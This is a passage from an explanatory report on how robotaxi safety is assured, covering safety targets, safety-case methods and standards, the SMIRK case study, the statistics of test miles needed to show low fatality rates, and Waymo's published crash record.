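| Total | 1.10 | 0.85 | −23% |

The robotaxi is safer than human drivers on average but twice as dangerous to pedestrians. If pedestrian deaths are given more weight, the comparison depends on the weight chosen. Counting one pedestrian death as two occupant deaths makes the robotaxi slightly safer, at 1.25 against 1.30 for human drivers, but counting it as three makes the robotaxi worse, at 1.65 against 1.50. The maker would also struggle to detect the problem from deaths alone, because over the fleet's 25 million miles a year, the human rate implies one pedestrian death every 20 years and the robotaxi's rate implies one every ten.

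Koopman concludes that no single number is enough. He wants makers to meet several separate minimum requirements, so that a good result on one cannot make up for a failure on another. These include beating the average, driving defensively, complying with traffic law, creating no substantial extra risk for any identifiable group of road users, and not increasing the risk of the transport system as a whole. He and Widen object to leaving out crashes that were legally someone else's fault. They imagine robotaxis that are involved in twice as many rear-end crashes as human-driven cars. The driver behind is blamed each time, but the robotaxis' unexpected braking may be part of the cause.

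The industry partly agrees. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy* (2025) quotes Waymo as saying that no single metric or method can evaluate safety.

The main reply to Koopman is that more people will die if deployment is delayed. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes a surgeon who points to more than 39,000 American road deaths in one year. Koopman and Widen cite a 2017 report that popularised the idea of deploying the cars once they are 10% safer than human drivers. This is a strong argument against anyone who demands perfection, but Koopman asks only for a reasonable human standard on each requirement. The two sides disagree about cases like the one in the table, where keeping the robotaxi off the road would lead to more deaths in total and allowing it would lead to more pedestrian deaths. Koopman accepts that his approach might save somewhat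 fewer lives at first, but he thinks the public would reject the alternative. A 2018 study that he and Widen cite offers some evidence for caution about public acceptance. It found that people might tolerate cars four to five times as safe as a human driver, but that broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement.

Some of his requirements are harder to defend. One reader of his essay replied that robotaxis may let people make trips they would otherwise not make, and that society has to weigh the value of those trips against the added risk. The rule about identifiable groups also needs limits, because if analysts compare enough groups, some will show a higher injury rate by chance. The maker and the authority should therefore name the groups before they look at the data.

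For the robotaxi, a reasonable target would set separate limits for pedestrian injuries and for all injuries. Both limits would use attentive drivers of new cars on the same streets as the baseline.

### The parts of a safety case

The safety case has to connect that target to test results. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a widely used way to diagram this connection. The top element is a goal, a claim such as "the robotaxi is acceptably safe in its design domain". A strategy explains how the argument divides this goal into smaller ones. The division continues until evidence, which GSN calls a solution, can support each goal directly. Other elements give the context in which a goal applies and the assumptions behind it. A careful author also records reasons why a claim might be false or a step in the argument might not hold.

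A neat diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) can still contain a bad argument. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) notes that GSN offers little guidance on whether the evidence is sufficient. Teams sometimes draw the diagram only after they have made the decisions it documents.

### What UL 4600, ISO/TS 5083 and Assurance 2.0 add

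UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, widens what the safety case has to cover. Koopman and Widen explain that it counts damage to property and the environment as losses, and considers the vehicle's total risk as well as each separate hazard. It includes long lists of prompts to help people writing the case avoid overlooking things. Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan (2026), in *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, add that the case extends to infrastructure and company processes, with guidance on matters such as software tools and safety culture. However, UL 4600 leaves the definition of "safe" to whoever writes the case, so the robotaxi's maker must still choose a target.

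ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification from 2025, deals more with the engineering work. Mudunuri and colleagues describe its risk criteria, validation metrics and layered verification. Chen and colleagues use it to divide the work after deployment into monitoring, incident handling, change management and field updates. For example, when the robotaxi's maker retrains its model, change management would include assessing the effects, repeating tests and updating the safety case. The specification covers levels 3 and 4. However, the scope clause that BSI publishes exempts any system already in operation or under development before the specification was published, so a maker that began work in 2023 could choose not to apply it.

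Assurance 2.0 is a method for building the argument, developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. It allows five kinds of step:

- making an abstract claim more specific
- replacing a claim with an equivalent or more useful one
- dividing a claim into parts
- supporting a claim by calculation
- bringing in evidence

Side claims explain why a step is justified. The method also makes doubts, called "defeaters", a formal part of the case. The people writing the case have to answer each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk, which pushes them to look for ways the system could be unsafe.

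This thoroughness makes the case very large. Chen and colleagues, one of whom works at the self-driving company Wayve, applied Assurance 2.0 to Wayve's end-to-end system. Their scheme produces at least 150 subcases before anyone adds a doubt. They built spreadsheet templates to manage the case, and acknowledge that people from different disciplines often find large cases hard to follow.

### A robotaxi at an unsignalled crossing

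The following fragment covers one situation in the robotaxi's design domain, a pedestrian crossing without traffic lights. All its figures are invented.

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal G1 | At unsignalled crossings, the robotaxi injures no more pedestrians per million passes than attentive drivers of new cars do |
| Context | City streets within the design domain, one fixed version of the model |
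| Strategy | Argue separately that the car slows down, reacts and stops |
| Goal G2 | The car slows to 30 km/h before any crossing with parked vehicles beside it |
| Goal G3 | The car starts to brake within half a second of a pedestrian coming into view |
| Goal G4 | From 30 km/h, the car stops within 10 metres on a dry road and 13 metres on a wet one, including the reaction time |
| Assumption A1 | Pedestrians come into view at least 15 metres ahead |
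| Evidence for G2 | Logs of 10,000 passes |
| Evidence for G3 | 50,000 simulated approaches |
| Evidence for G4 | 200 track runs with an adult-sized dummy, all successful |
| Doubt D1 | The model may react later to wheelchair users than to people on foot |

The arithmetic is sound because both stopping distances are shorter than 15 metres, so an assessor might examine the assumption first. A delivery van beside the crossing could hide a child until the car is 8 metres away, and on a dry road the car would then hit the child at about 17 km/h. The maker could have the car slow down further whenever something blocks its view. The maker could also measure the sight distance at every crossing, but those measurements would not be enough on their own because parked vans move.

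The track runs are weak evidence too. Tests with an adult-sized dummy show little about how the model reacts to a child. Even for adults, a car that failed one run in a hundred would have about a 13% chance of completing 200 runs without a failure. If the maker did the runs before retraining the model on cyclists in the rain, it also tested a different model from the one in the cars.

Next, the assessor would ask how G1 follows from the smaller goals. G1 compares the robotaxi with attentive human drivers, but the fragment doesn't include the rate at which those drivers injure pedestrians at such crossings. The maker needs that rate and a side claim explaining why a car that meets G2, G3 and G4 would injure fewer people.

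The strategy has a more serious gap, because it ends when the car stops. Koopman and Widen describe a real crash in which another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but hit the person and stopped. It then lost track of the pedestrian and pulled over, dragging the person underneath. A car could meet every goal from G2 to G4 and still do this. The maker should add a goal that, after hitting someone, the car does not move until it is clear where that person is.

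Any standard list of questions could miss such a gap. A proposal for the UN guidance, recorded by UNECE, states that makers must tailor each safety case to the system and that assessors must judge it on its own merits. The assessment therefore depends heavily on the individual assessor's experience and imagination.

### How safety cases fail

Confirmation bias is common in safety cases because the people who write them usually want the product to go on sale, so they tend to look for evidence that it is safe. Defeaters, which are doubts about the argument, are meant to counter this, but the same people can write weak ones and answer them easily. Chen and colleagues list confirmation bias and handling defeaters in practice among the problems that Assurance 2.0 has not solved. An assessor from outside the project has less reason to overlook weaknesses in the argument.

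Sometimes the evidence is genuine but has little to do with the claim. In the part of the Wayve safety case on testing staff, the evidence consists of CVs and reports that check them against criteria for qualifications and experience. These documents can show that a test manager is competent, but they only indirectly support a claim about how the car drives. A large file of them could look thorough while containing little about driving.

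Assumptions can also become false after approval without anyone noticing. Safe Autonomy, Koopman's blog, recommends safety performance indicators, measurements that help check whether a case's assumptions still hold. For A1, the robotaxis could record how far ahead each pedestrian came into view and alert the maker when the distance was under 15 metres. With 500 cars on the road, the maker might learn within days that the assumption was wrong, before a child stepped out from behind a van.

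There is little direct evidence on whether safety cases make products safer. A fair comparison would need similar companies with and without safety cases, and enough accidents to reveal a difference. Individual accidents can show what a bad safety case misses. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the main dangers, partly because many people involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. It also concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

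## Assuring the learned component: requirements, data, training and verification

Nobody can review a trained model line by line, so engineers support the argument about the crossing by controlling and documenting what they can check: the model's requirements, its training data and the tests it has passed.

### ISO 21448 and harm without a malfunction

ISO 21448 (2022), the companion standard to ISO 26262, covers harm that occurs without a malfunction, such as when low sun dazzles a robotaxi's cameras. Engineers call its subject safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). The standard covers reasonably foreseeable misuse but not deliberate attacks.

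*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes the SOTIF process as a loop. Engineers specify what the function should do, list the ways it could behave dangerously and judge the consequences. If a risk is too high, they look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that expose the weakness, such as low sun on a wet road. If the car's expected response is unacceptable, they change the function and repeat the process. The robotaxi's maker might fit a camera that copes better with glare, add training data recorded at dusk, or keep the cars off west-facing streets in the evening.

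Testing then includes verification, which checks the hazardous scenarios engineers already know about, and validation, which searches for ones nobody has listed. If a test car meets two people carrying a large mirror across the street and the model mistakes the reflected road for a clear one, the team adds the scenario to the known list and changes the function again. The team repeats this process until it judges that its cars are unlikely enough to meet further unknown hazards. This is the hardest judgement in the process, because the team has to estimate how often its cars will meet hazards it has never thought of.

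ISO 21448 leaves each company to decide how to collect its evidence and how to argue that there is enough of it.

### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, gives a more detailed procedure for assuring a single learned component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) divide the work into six stages in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Each stage produces part of the safety case, and the team may have to return to an earlier stage if it finds a problem later.

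| Stage | Main product | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The safety requirements that fall to the learned component | The team relies on a human backup who has stopped paying attention |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable limits for performance and robustness | The limits miss part of what people mean by "pedestrian" |
| 3. Data | Separate sets for development, internal tests and verification | Rare combinations of conditions are missing |
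| 4. Training | A model and a log of the choices behind it | The model fits its training data but does badly on new data |
| 5. Verification | Results on data the developers never saw | Test data leaks to the developers, or a proof about tiny pixel changes says little about rain |
| 6. Deployment | Tests in the whole system and a log of expected errors | An assumption, such as daylight, stops being true |

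Hawkins and colleagues follow one requirement through the early stages. The car must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct positions, from 50 metres away. A detector marks each pedestrian with a box, so the requirement becomes a rule that no box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person. Engineers can measure this, but the rule doesn't specify whether a child on a scooter counts as a pedestrian, so the people who label the images have to decide.

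How people decide on the labels for data can greatly affect the results. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye scans in which the same model made 30% fewer errors when three specialists resolved their disagreements over the labels than when the researchers used the same specialists' majority vote.

Gaps in the data are harder to close. In another of their examples, a system has to recognise 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of obstruction. That makes 16,856 combinations, and adding five vehicle speeds would raise the total to 84,280. A team cannot collect data for all of them, so it has to record which ones are missing and explain why the system is still safe without them.

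For verification, a separate team collects difficult cases and hides them from the developers. If developers saw the failures, they could train the model on those images without fixing the underlying weakness. Deployment brings further problems, such as a network that runs fast enough on a developer's computer but can be too slow on the car's.

AMLAS does not set the acceptable level of risk. That level comes from the safety work on the whole vehicle, so a team could follow all six AMLAS stages with a target that is far too lenient.

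### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, published in December 2024, applies similar ideas to road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Its scope is unsafe behaviour caused by inadequate AI outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors, so it covers a damaged memory chip as well as a badly chosen training set.

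The ISO document goes further than AMLAS in two main areas. It gives data sets their own life cycle, with a safety analysis and continuing maintenance, and it has a long chapter on the period after launch. That chapter covers data from the field, periodic re-evaluation of the safety argument, and the retraining and re-approval of models. If new electric scooters appeared in the robotaxi's city, for instance, the maker would have to ask whether its old data still supported its claims. An ISO draft from August 2024 included an analysis of where ISO 26262 falls short for machine learning and an example argument for a trained vehicle function.

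The specification focuses on machine learning but does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail. ISO already lists it for revision.

### The SMIRK safety case

Borg and colleagues built SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. They published its code, its data and a complete safety case for its learned component. The safety case follows AMLAS and includes 34 items of documentation and evidence. SMIRK is therefore one of the few systems whose safety argument outsiders can check against the numbers.

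The team kept the task easy. The simulated car drives on a rural road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. A radar reports any object that the car would hit within four seconds. A neural network then checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data. This network has learned to compress and rebuild familiar images, so a poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unfamiliar, and in that case SMIRK does not brake. The team calls this second check, together with a few common-sense rules, a safety cage.

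The cage exists because the team found two hazards. If the system misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian may die, but the driver can still brake. Braking for no reason can also be fatal, and the driver has no chance to counteract it. The robotaxi has no driver to catch a missed pedestrian, so its maker could not simply weigh the two hazards the same way.

For data, the team had eight simulated people walk 616 routes each. It trained the network on three adults in casual or business clothes. The verification set contained three others, a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker, and engineers from a company that had not developed the model ran the verification. They obtained these results:

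| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m, as a share of all images | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Runs of five frames with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% in the requirement, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

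The first row includes images with no pedestrian, so even a nearly perfect detector scores only about 96%. Without the cage, the detector produced too many false detections. Adding the cage fixed this but raised the share of missed pedestrians about eighteenfold.

The last row shows that the component fails one of its written requirements, although Borg and colleagues conclude that it meets them all. The requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-frame runs. With the cage, SMIRK had two or more misses in 2.3% of runs, which the team counted as a pass because they used a limit of 3%.

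The averages also don't show which people were missed. Of the 2,762 misses the cage added, 2,546 were images of the construction worker, presumably because nobody in the training data wore road-work clothing. If the three people appeared equally often within 50 metres, SMIRK missed the construction worker in about 9% of images at that range. That is above the 7% limit, although the average for all three was well below it. The team examined children separately, as the group it considered most troublesome, and SMIRK passed. It published the figures for the construction worker but didn't comment on them.

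The limits have weak support. The 93% figure comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance that only illustrates what a requirement might look like. Borg and colleagues tested whether SMIRK could reach it, but their test does not show that 93% is safe.

Borg and colleagues also tested the complete system in 25 pedestrian scenarios, selected from 2,430 possible combinations so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. SMIRK braked in all 25, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two, even though the detector had worked correctly. In one of these, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and braking barely slowed the car. SMIRK never braked for spheres, cubes, cones or pyramids, but the simulated road contained no other objects to confuse with a person, which they acknowledge is a serious limit of simulated data. The results therefore give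 little evidence of how SMIRK would respond to dogs, rubbish bins or shopping trolleys.

### Why repeated looks at a pedestrian are not independent

A detector sees the same pedestrian in many frames, so a modest miss rate can look harmless if misses are wrongly assumed to be independent. Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in 1% of frames. If misses were independent, the chance of ten in a row would be 0.01^10, or 1 in 10^20. At ten frames a second, those frames span one second, in which a robotaxi at 60 km/h travels about 17 metres. The robotaxi would then almost never travel that far without detecting the person ahead.

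Treating the frames as independent is a mistake, because all ten show the same person in the same coat and the same light. Suppose that for one pedestrian in 200, the model misses the person in 99% of frames, and that for everyone else it misses about 0.5%. The average miss rate is still about 1%, but the chance that the model misses a pedestrian in ten frames in a row is about 0.005 × 0.99^10, or roughly 1 in 220.

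SMIRK's results show the same effect. Without the cage, the detector missed pedestrians in about 0.14% of the images that contained one within 80 metres. If those misses had been independent, about 0.002% of five-frame runs would have contained two or more misses. The team measured 0.13%, about 70 times as many. The cage further correlates results across frames, because once it rejects an object, such as a construction worker, it keeps rejecting it whatever later images show.

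The AMLAS guidance by Hawkins and colleagues gives the example of a detector that is less than 80% accurate on some frames and compensates by taking a majority vote over several. This example needs care because the benefit of voting depends on how independent the errors are. With five frames, 80% accuracy and independent errors, the majority would be right 94% of the time. If the detector were either right in all five frames or wrong in all five, the majority would still be right only 80% of the time.

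The robotaxi's maker should therefore count people as well as frames. It could, for example, limit the share of pedestrians the model fails to respond to for half a second or more. Counting people also shows how much evidence a test set provides. SMIRK's verification set has 208,884 images, but its pedestrian images come from 1,848 simulated walks by three people.

### What survives in an end-to-end model

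SMIRK's team could set a limit for missed pedestrians because SMIRK has a pedestrian detector. The robotaxi's model turns sensor data into a driving path and may never produce a list of pedestrians, so its maker has to write requirements for what the car does, for example that it starts to brake within half a second of a pedestrian coming into view. The first stage of AMLAS then narrows the problem much less, because nearly all the car's driving requirements apply to one component.

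The work on data carries over best. The maker can still list the streets, weather and road users that the recordings must include, and look for gaps. But the labels are different because a model that imitates people learns from how they drove. A recording of someone speeding past a crossing is in effect a wrong label, so the maker has to check the quality of the driving as well as the images.

The training log and the hidden verification data also remain useful, although recordings are a weaker test of a driving model than of a detector. If the model brakes later than the person in the recording did, the recording can't show what would have happened next. More of the evidence therefore has to come from simulation and test drives, where the car's actions affect what its sensors pick up next.

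Some end-to-end models also produce a map of occupied space, and the maker could set limits on how often pedestrians are missing from that map. An accurate map is evidence of safe driving only if the model uses it to choose its path. Engineers could test this by erasing a pedestrian from the map and checking whether the planned path changes.

The robotaxi's end-to-end design hampers the diagnosis of failures most of all. SMIRK's engineers could see that the detector had found the construction worker and the safety cage had rejected him, whereas the robotaxi's engineers might see only that the car braked late. This difficulty is one of the concerns behind Japan's proposal to the UN on end-to-end systems.

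### Safety-case patterns for SimLingo

A vision-language-action model can also take instructions in words, which creates a hazard that SMIRK did not have. A passenger might tell the car to reverse while someone is standing behind it. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in SimLingo, a research model that drives from camera images in the CARLA simulator.

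Yu and colleagues started with a hazard analysis of nine situations, including junctions, overtaking and reversing, and asked what a dangerous instruction could cause in each. Hazard analysis normally covers only what can go wrong, but they added "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car follows a safe instruction. From these they developed two patterns, which are reusable templates for part of a safety case. The first is used to argue that the system rejects dangerous instructions, and the second that it accepts safe ones. The system must do both, because a car that ignored every instruction would satisfy the first pattern but would also ignore a sick passenger who asked it to stop.

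Whether an instruction is safe depends on the situation. "Turn left" is fine at an empty junction but dangerous when a tram is coming. If the robotaxi took spoken instructions, its maker would need test cases that pair each instruction with a scene, and would need to measure separately how often the system accepts dangerous instructions and how often it refuses safe ones. A single accuracy figure could be high even if the system accepted many dangerous instructions, because most passengers ask for reasonable things.

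The patterns cover only a small part of the safety case. Yu and colleagues develop only the goals about instructions. They don't develop another of SimLingo's main safety goals, that it processes camera information properly, although SMIRK's whole safety case dealt with a narrow version of that goal. They leave uncertainty, ambiguous or malicious instructions, and conflicts between instructions and visual input to future work. Their procedure also takes the evidence for each claim from the system's existing documentation, so a team that followed it too literally could rely on the tests it already had and never run others it needed.

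### What an auditor can check

Authorities have little guidance on how to judge such evidence. In March 2025, Britain and Germany proposed a UN group on AI in vehicles. They argued that makers were already using AI for safety-critical functions, while authorities had no frame of reference for auditing how makers developed it (GlobalAutoRegs, *AI*, 2025). WP.29 agreed to set up the group. Its co-chairs come from Britain, Japan and the United States (GlobalAutoRegs, *AI informal group status report to GRVA*, 2026).

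The group is writing a reference document on how the industry uses AI, what the risks are and how companies manage them. An April 2026 draft of its risk catalogue, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists 23 risks across five stages, from specification to use on the road. They include poisoned training data, too few tests, and conditions that change after training. Britain proposed six more that concern the company, such as developers verifying their own work and poor control of changes.

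In June the group limited the document's use cases to driving functions and asked for another year, GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports. WP.29 agreed, and the formal document is now due at its June 2027 session. In July the group's chairs backed reworking the draft to fix its structure and separate core concepts from particular implementations, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Working documents are due 12 weeks before the session, so the group has until about March. Regulation 185 should take effect in January, so the first authorities to assess a robotaxi under it may not have the reference document.

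The document will not be binding, and some governments expect to need more. When WP.29 set up the group, the EU's representative insisted that the group's work should not rule out later requirements. A year later, Sweden's representative said that authorities would eventually need to know how to assess the use of AI.

In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed that manufacturers run an audited AI management system alongside their existing systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the system would cover data, model development, verification, changes and monitoring on the road. The proposal would regulate how a company works, without setting technical requirements for the model or requiring AI tests for particular products or re-approval of each model update.

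There are good reasons to regulate the process. A fixed test for neural networks could soon become outdated, and makers could train their models to pass it. Many decisions that affect safety also can't be seen in the finished model. For example, an auditor could learn within minutes from SMIRK's data records that its training data contained no construction workers, which nobody could tell from its weights.

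The same case shows how a careful process can still reach a wrong conclusion. SMIRK's team held formal document inspections, hid its verification data and used independent testers. It still declared a requirement met that its own figures showed it had missed. An auditor who checked only whether each step had taken place would probably have approved the system. Audits therefore need to include the results. For the robotaxi, an auditor could:

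- compare every limit in the results with the original requirement, and ask who approved any change
- ask for miss rates for separate groups, such as children, wheelchair users and road workers, before and after each new safety mechanism
- pick verification recordings at random and search the training data for near-copies
- have the company rerun part of the verification on the exact model in the cars
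- ask to see a retrained model that the company decided not to release, and the reasons

None of these checks requires a UN test for neural networks, so they could fit into the Dutch system.

The proposal to drop re-approval is harder to accept. It conflicts with the UN document on AI that treats each retrained model as a new version that needs to be reassessed. Dropping re-approval would let makers fix a dangerous fault without waiting for an authority. But if retraining made the robotaxi worse at noticing road workers, all 500 cars could receive the change overnight, and the authority might not learn of it until the next audit or the first injury.

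## Testing the whole vehicle: scenarios, simulation and road miles

A model that passes verification still has to work in a car that may have worn tyres or a dirty lens, and around other people. The UN rules require evidence from simulation, track tests and public roads because each has weaknesses that the others can partly offset.

In a simulator, the maker can repeat a dangerous encounter thousands of times and change one condition at a time without hurting anyone, but the results depend on how accurately the software models sensors, tyres and people. A track test uses the real car and real brakes, but a crew has to set up each run, and dummies don't reproduce the way people hesitate or change their minds. Driving on public roads exposes the car to situations nobody thought of, but the maker has to wait for them to happen, and other road users share the risk.

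The robotaxi's maker could use simulation, track tests and road driving in a loop. Suppose a test car with a safety driver records a parked delivery van blocking the view of a crossing. Engineers rebuild the scene in the simulator, vary the light, the van's position and the walking speed of a child on the crossing over 20,000 runs, and find that the car brakes late at dusk. They repeat the 30 worst cases on a track with a child-sized dummy to check both the car and the simulator's accuracy. After fixing the problem, they do more road driving to see whether the car now brakes for no reason beside other parked vans.

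Outside testers can also combine methods. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source level 4 system, in simulation and on the University of Michigan's test track. It showed only 6 of the 14 driving competencies tested and crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The tests also found unsafe scenarios, some of them previously unknown. A few thousand miles are enough to reveal a crash rate this high, but a safer system takes far longer to assess.

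### How many miles without a death

Suppose a car causes deaths at a constant average rate of r per mile, independently of one another. Over m miles, the expected number of deaths is rm, and the chance of none is e^(−rm). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below r, the maker needs a distance over which a car with rate r would have only a 5% chance of causing no deaths:

e^(−rm) = 0.05, so m = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3.0 / r

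At a human rate of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, m is about 272 million miles, which would take the robotaxi fleet almost 11 years. If one death occurs during those miles, the maker has to add the probability of one death to the probability of none. The condition becomes e^(−rm) × (1 + rm) = 0.05, and m rises to about 431 million miles, which would take the fleet 17 years.

Kalra and Paddock reached nearly the same result, 275 million miles, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND. The figures differ because Kalra and Paddock used a slightly lower human rate of 1.09. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that a car is 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance that the test succeeds, would take about 11 billion miles.

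A test that allows no deaths can also fail cars that are safer than human drivers. A robotaxi that caused half as many deaths per mile as human drivers would have a 78% chance of at least one death within 272 million miles. Longer tests can allow a few deaths. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) cites an estimate of 6.62 billion test kilometres for a motorway with one fatal crash per 662 million kilometres. Human drivers would have about ten fatal crashes over that distance, so a car could have four and still show a statistically significant improvement.

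The EU regulation leads to similar distances. It gives an indicative criterion of 10^-7 deaths per hour of operation, which *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) describes as only one example of a criterion a maker may use. If the robotaxis averaged 20 miles per hour (an invented figure), this would equal 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles. The fleet would need to drive about 600 million miles without a death, which would take 24 years.

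Regulators therefore can't wait for such proof, and they require test miles for a different purpose. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) reports that California requires 50,000 test miles at each phase for light vehicles. The hypothetical fleet would drive that far in under 18 hours. Even a car that caused deaths at a thousand times the human rate would have a 58% chance of completing 50,000 miles without causing any. A test of this length can expose frequent faults but provides almost no evidence about deaths.

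### What injuries and earlier evidence can add

Injuries and airbag deployments are much more common than deaths, so they provide evidence sooner. The table applies the same formula to human crash rates from Waymo's safety data for five American urban areas, and to the death rate used above.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed with no such event | Time for the robotaxi fleet |
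|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.011 | 272 million | 11 years |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 7 months |
| Crash with an airbag deployment | 1.61 | 1.9 million | 27 days |
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 12 days |

Any large fleet will be in some injury crashes, but its maker can still show that it has fewer than human drivers would. At the human rate, the robotaxis would be in about 94 injury crashes a year. If they were in 30, the maker could be confident within the first year that their rate was lower.

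A low injury rate does not guarantee a low death rate, though. Among human drivers, the two rates are linked through shared causes such as speeding and drunk driving, which may not apply to a robotaxi. Suppose the model avoids nearly all ordinary collisions but fails to detect a person lying in the road, and kills someone this way once every 50 million miles. Its injury record would be excellent, yet it would cause nearly twice as many deaths per mile as human drivers.

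Relevant earlier evidence can shorten the test. A simple Bayesian calculation combines it with new data by multiplying the earlier death-free miles by a weight and adding them to the new ones. If an earlier model drove 200 million miles without a death and the maker counts them at half value, the new model needs 172 million death-free miles instead of 272 million. The maker has to choose the weight, because the calculation doesn't determine it. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) covers a similar choice that insurers face when a fleet moves to new roads. The maker should justify the weight before the new results arrive, because a high enough weight would make the new test almost unnecessary.

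### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has by far the most published driverless miles. Its latest comparison with a human benchmark covers 271.3 million miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes the reductions and enough other figures to work out the counts. The intervals in the table use the exact Poisson method, which is standard for rare events, and treat the human benchmark as a fixed number.

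| Crashes with | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 85–97% |
| An injured cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |

These reductions are much too large to be due to chance. But the first row combines deaths with serious injuries, so there is no separate death rate. At 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over this distance.

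The human benchmark comes from police crash records and traffic counts for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, but lacks the data to adjust for time of day. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

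Waymo's cars are also newer than the average car, but this explains little of the difference in bodily-injury claims. An analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, found that Waymo had 92% fewer of these claims than human-driven cars overall and 90% fewer than the latest human-driven cars.

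Empty miles make the robotaxis' injury rate look better, because a human-driven car always has at least one person inside who could be injured. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger. Empty miles can't explain the whole result, because airbag deployments depend much less on whether anyone is in the car and fell by the same 82%.

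The mix of crash types also differs. Front-to-rear crashes make up 88 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes, or 48%, compared with 17% in the human benchmark. Their rate is 48% lower than in the benchmark, but their share is larger because the total injury crash rate is lower by even more. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) explains that a type's share shrinks only if its rate falls by more than the total. Waymo's advantage is still among the smallest for front-to-rear crashes, which bears on Koopman and Widen's concern about robotaxis that brake unexpectedly.

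The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, independently compared Waymo's cars with human drivers. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counts only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that Waymo had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. That is a 68% reduction, with an interval of roughly 60% to 76% based on the 64 crashes. The reduction in injury crashes was 81%, close to Waymo's own figure.

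The results for single cities are less stable. IIHS found 35% fewer crashes in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's data show 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, the largest reduction among the four cities IIHS studied. The two comparisons count different crashes in different years, so both can be right, but a single city's figure depends on which crashes the analyst counts.

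IIHS was more critical of the federal data. Its researchers had to remove hundreds of duplicate records and judge from each description whether a person would have called the police. The crash reports do not include driverless mileage, and only Waymo voluntarily provides it, so the researchers could not calculate a crash rate for any other company.

Averages can also miss a specific failure. In April and May 2026, Waymo's cars were involved in 13 construction-zone incidents, and the company recalled its software and stopped using freeways (Curry, 2026, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). In some Bay Area cases, the software prioritised avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. Waymo changed the software and gradually returned to freeways from late July,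 but on 5 November three of its cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame.

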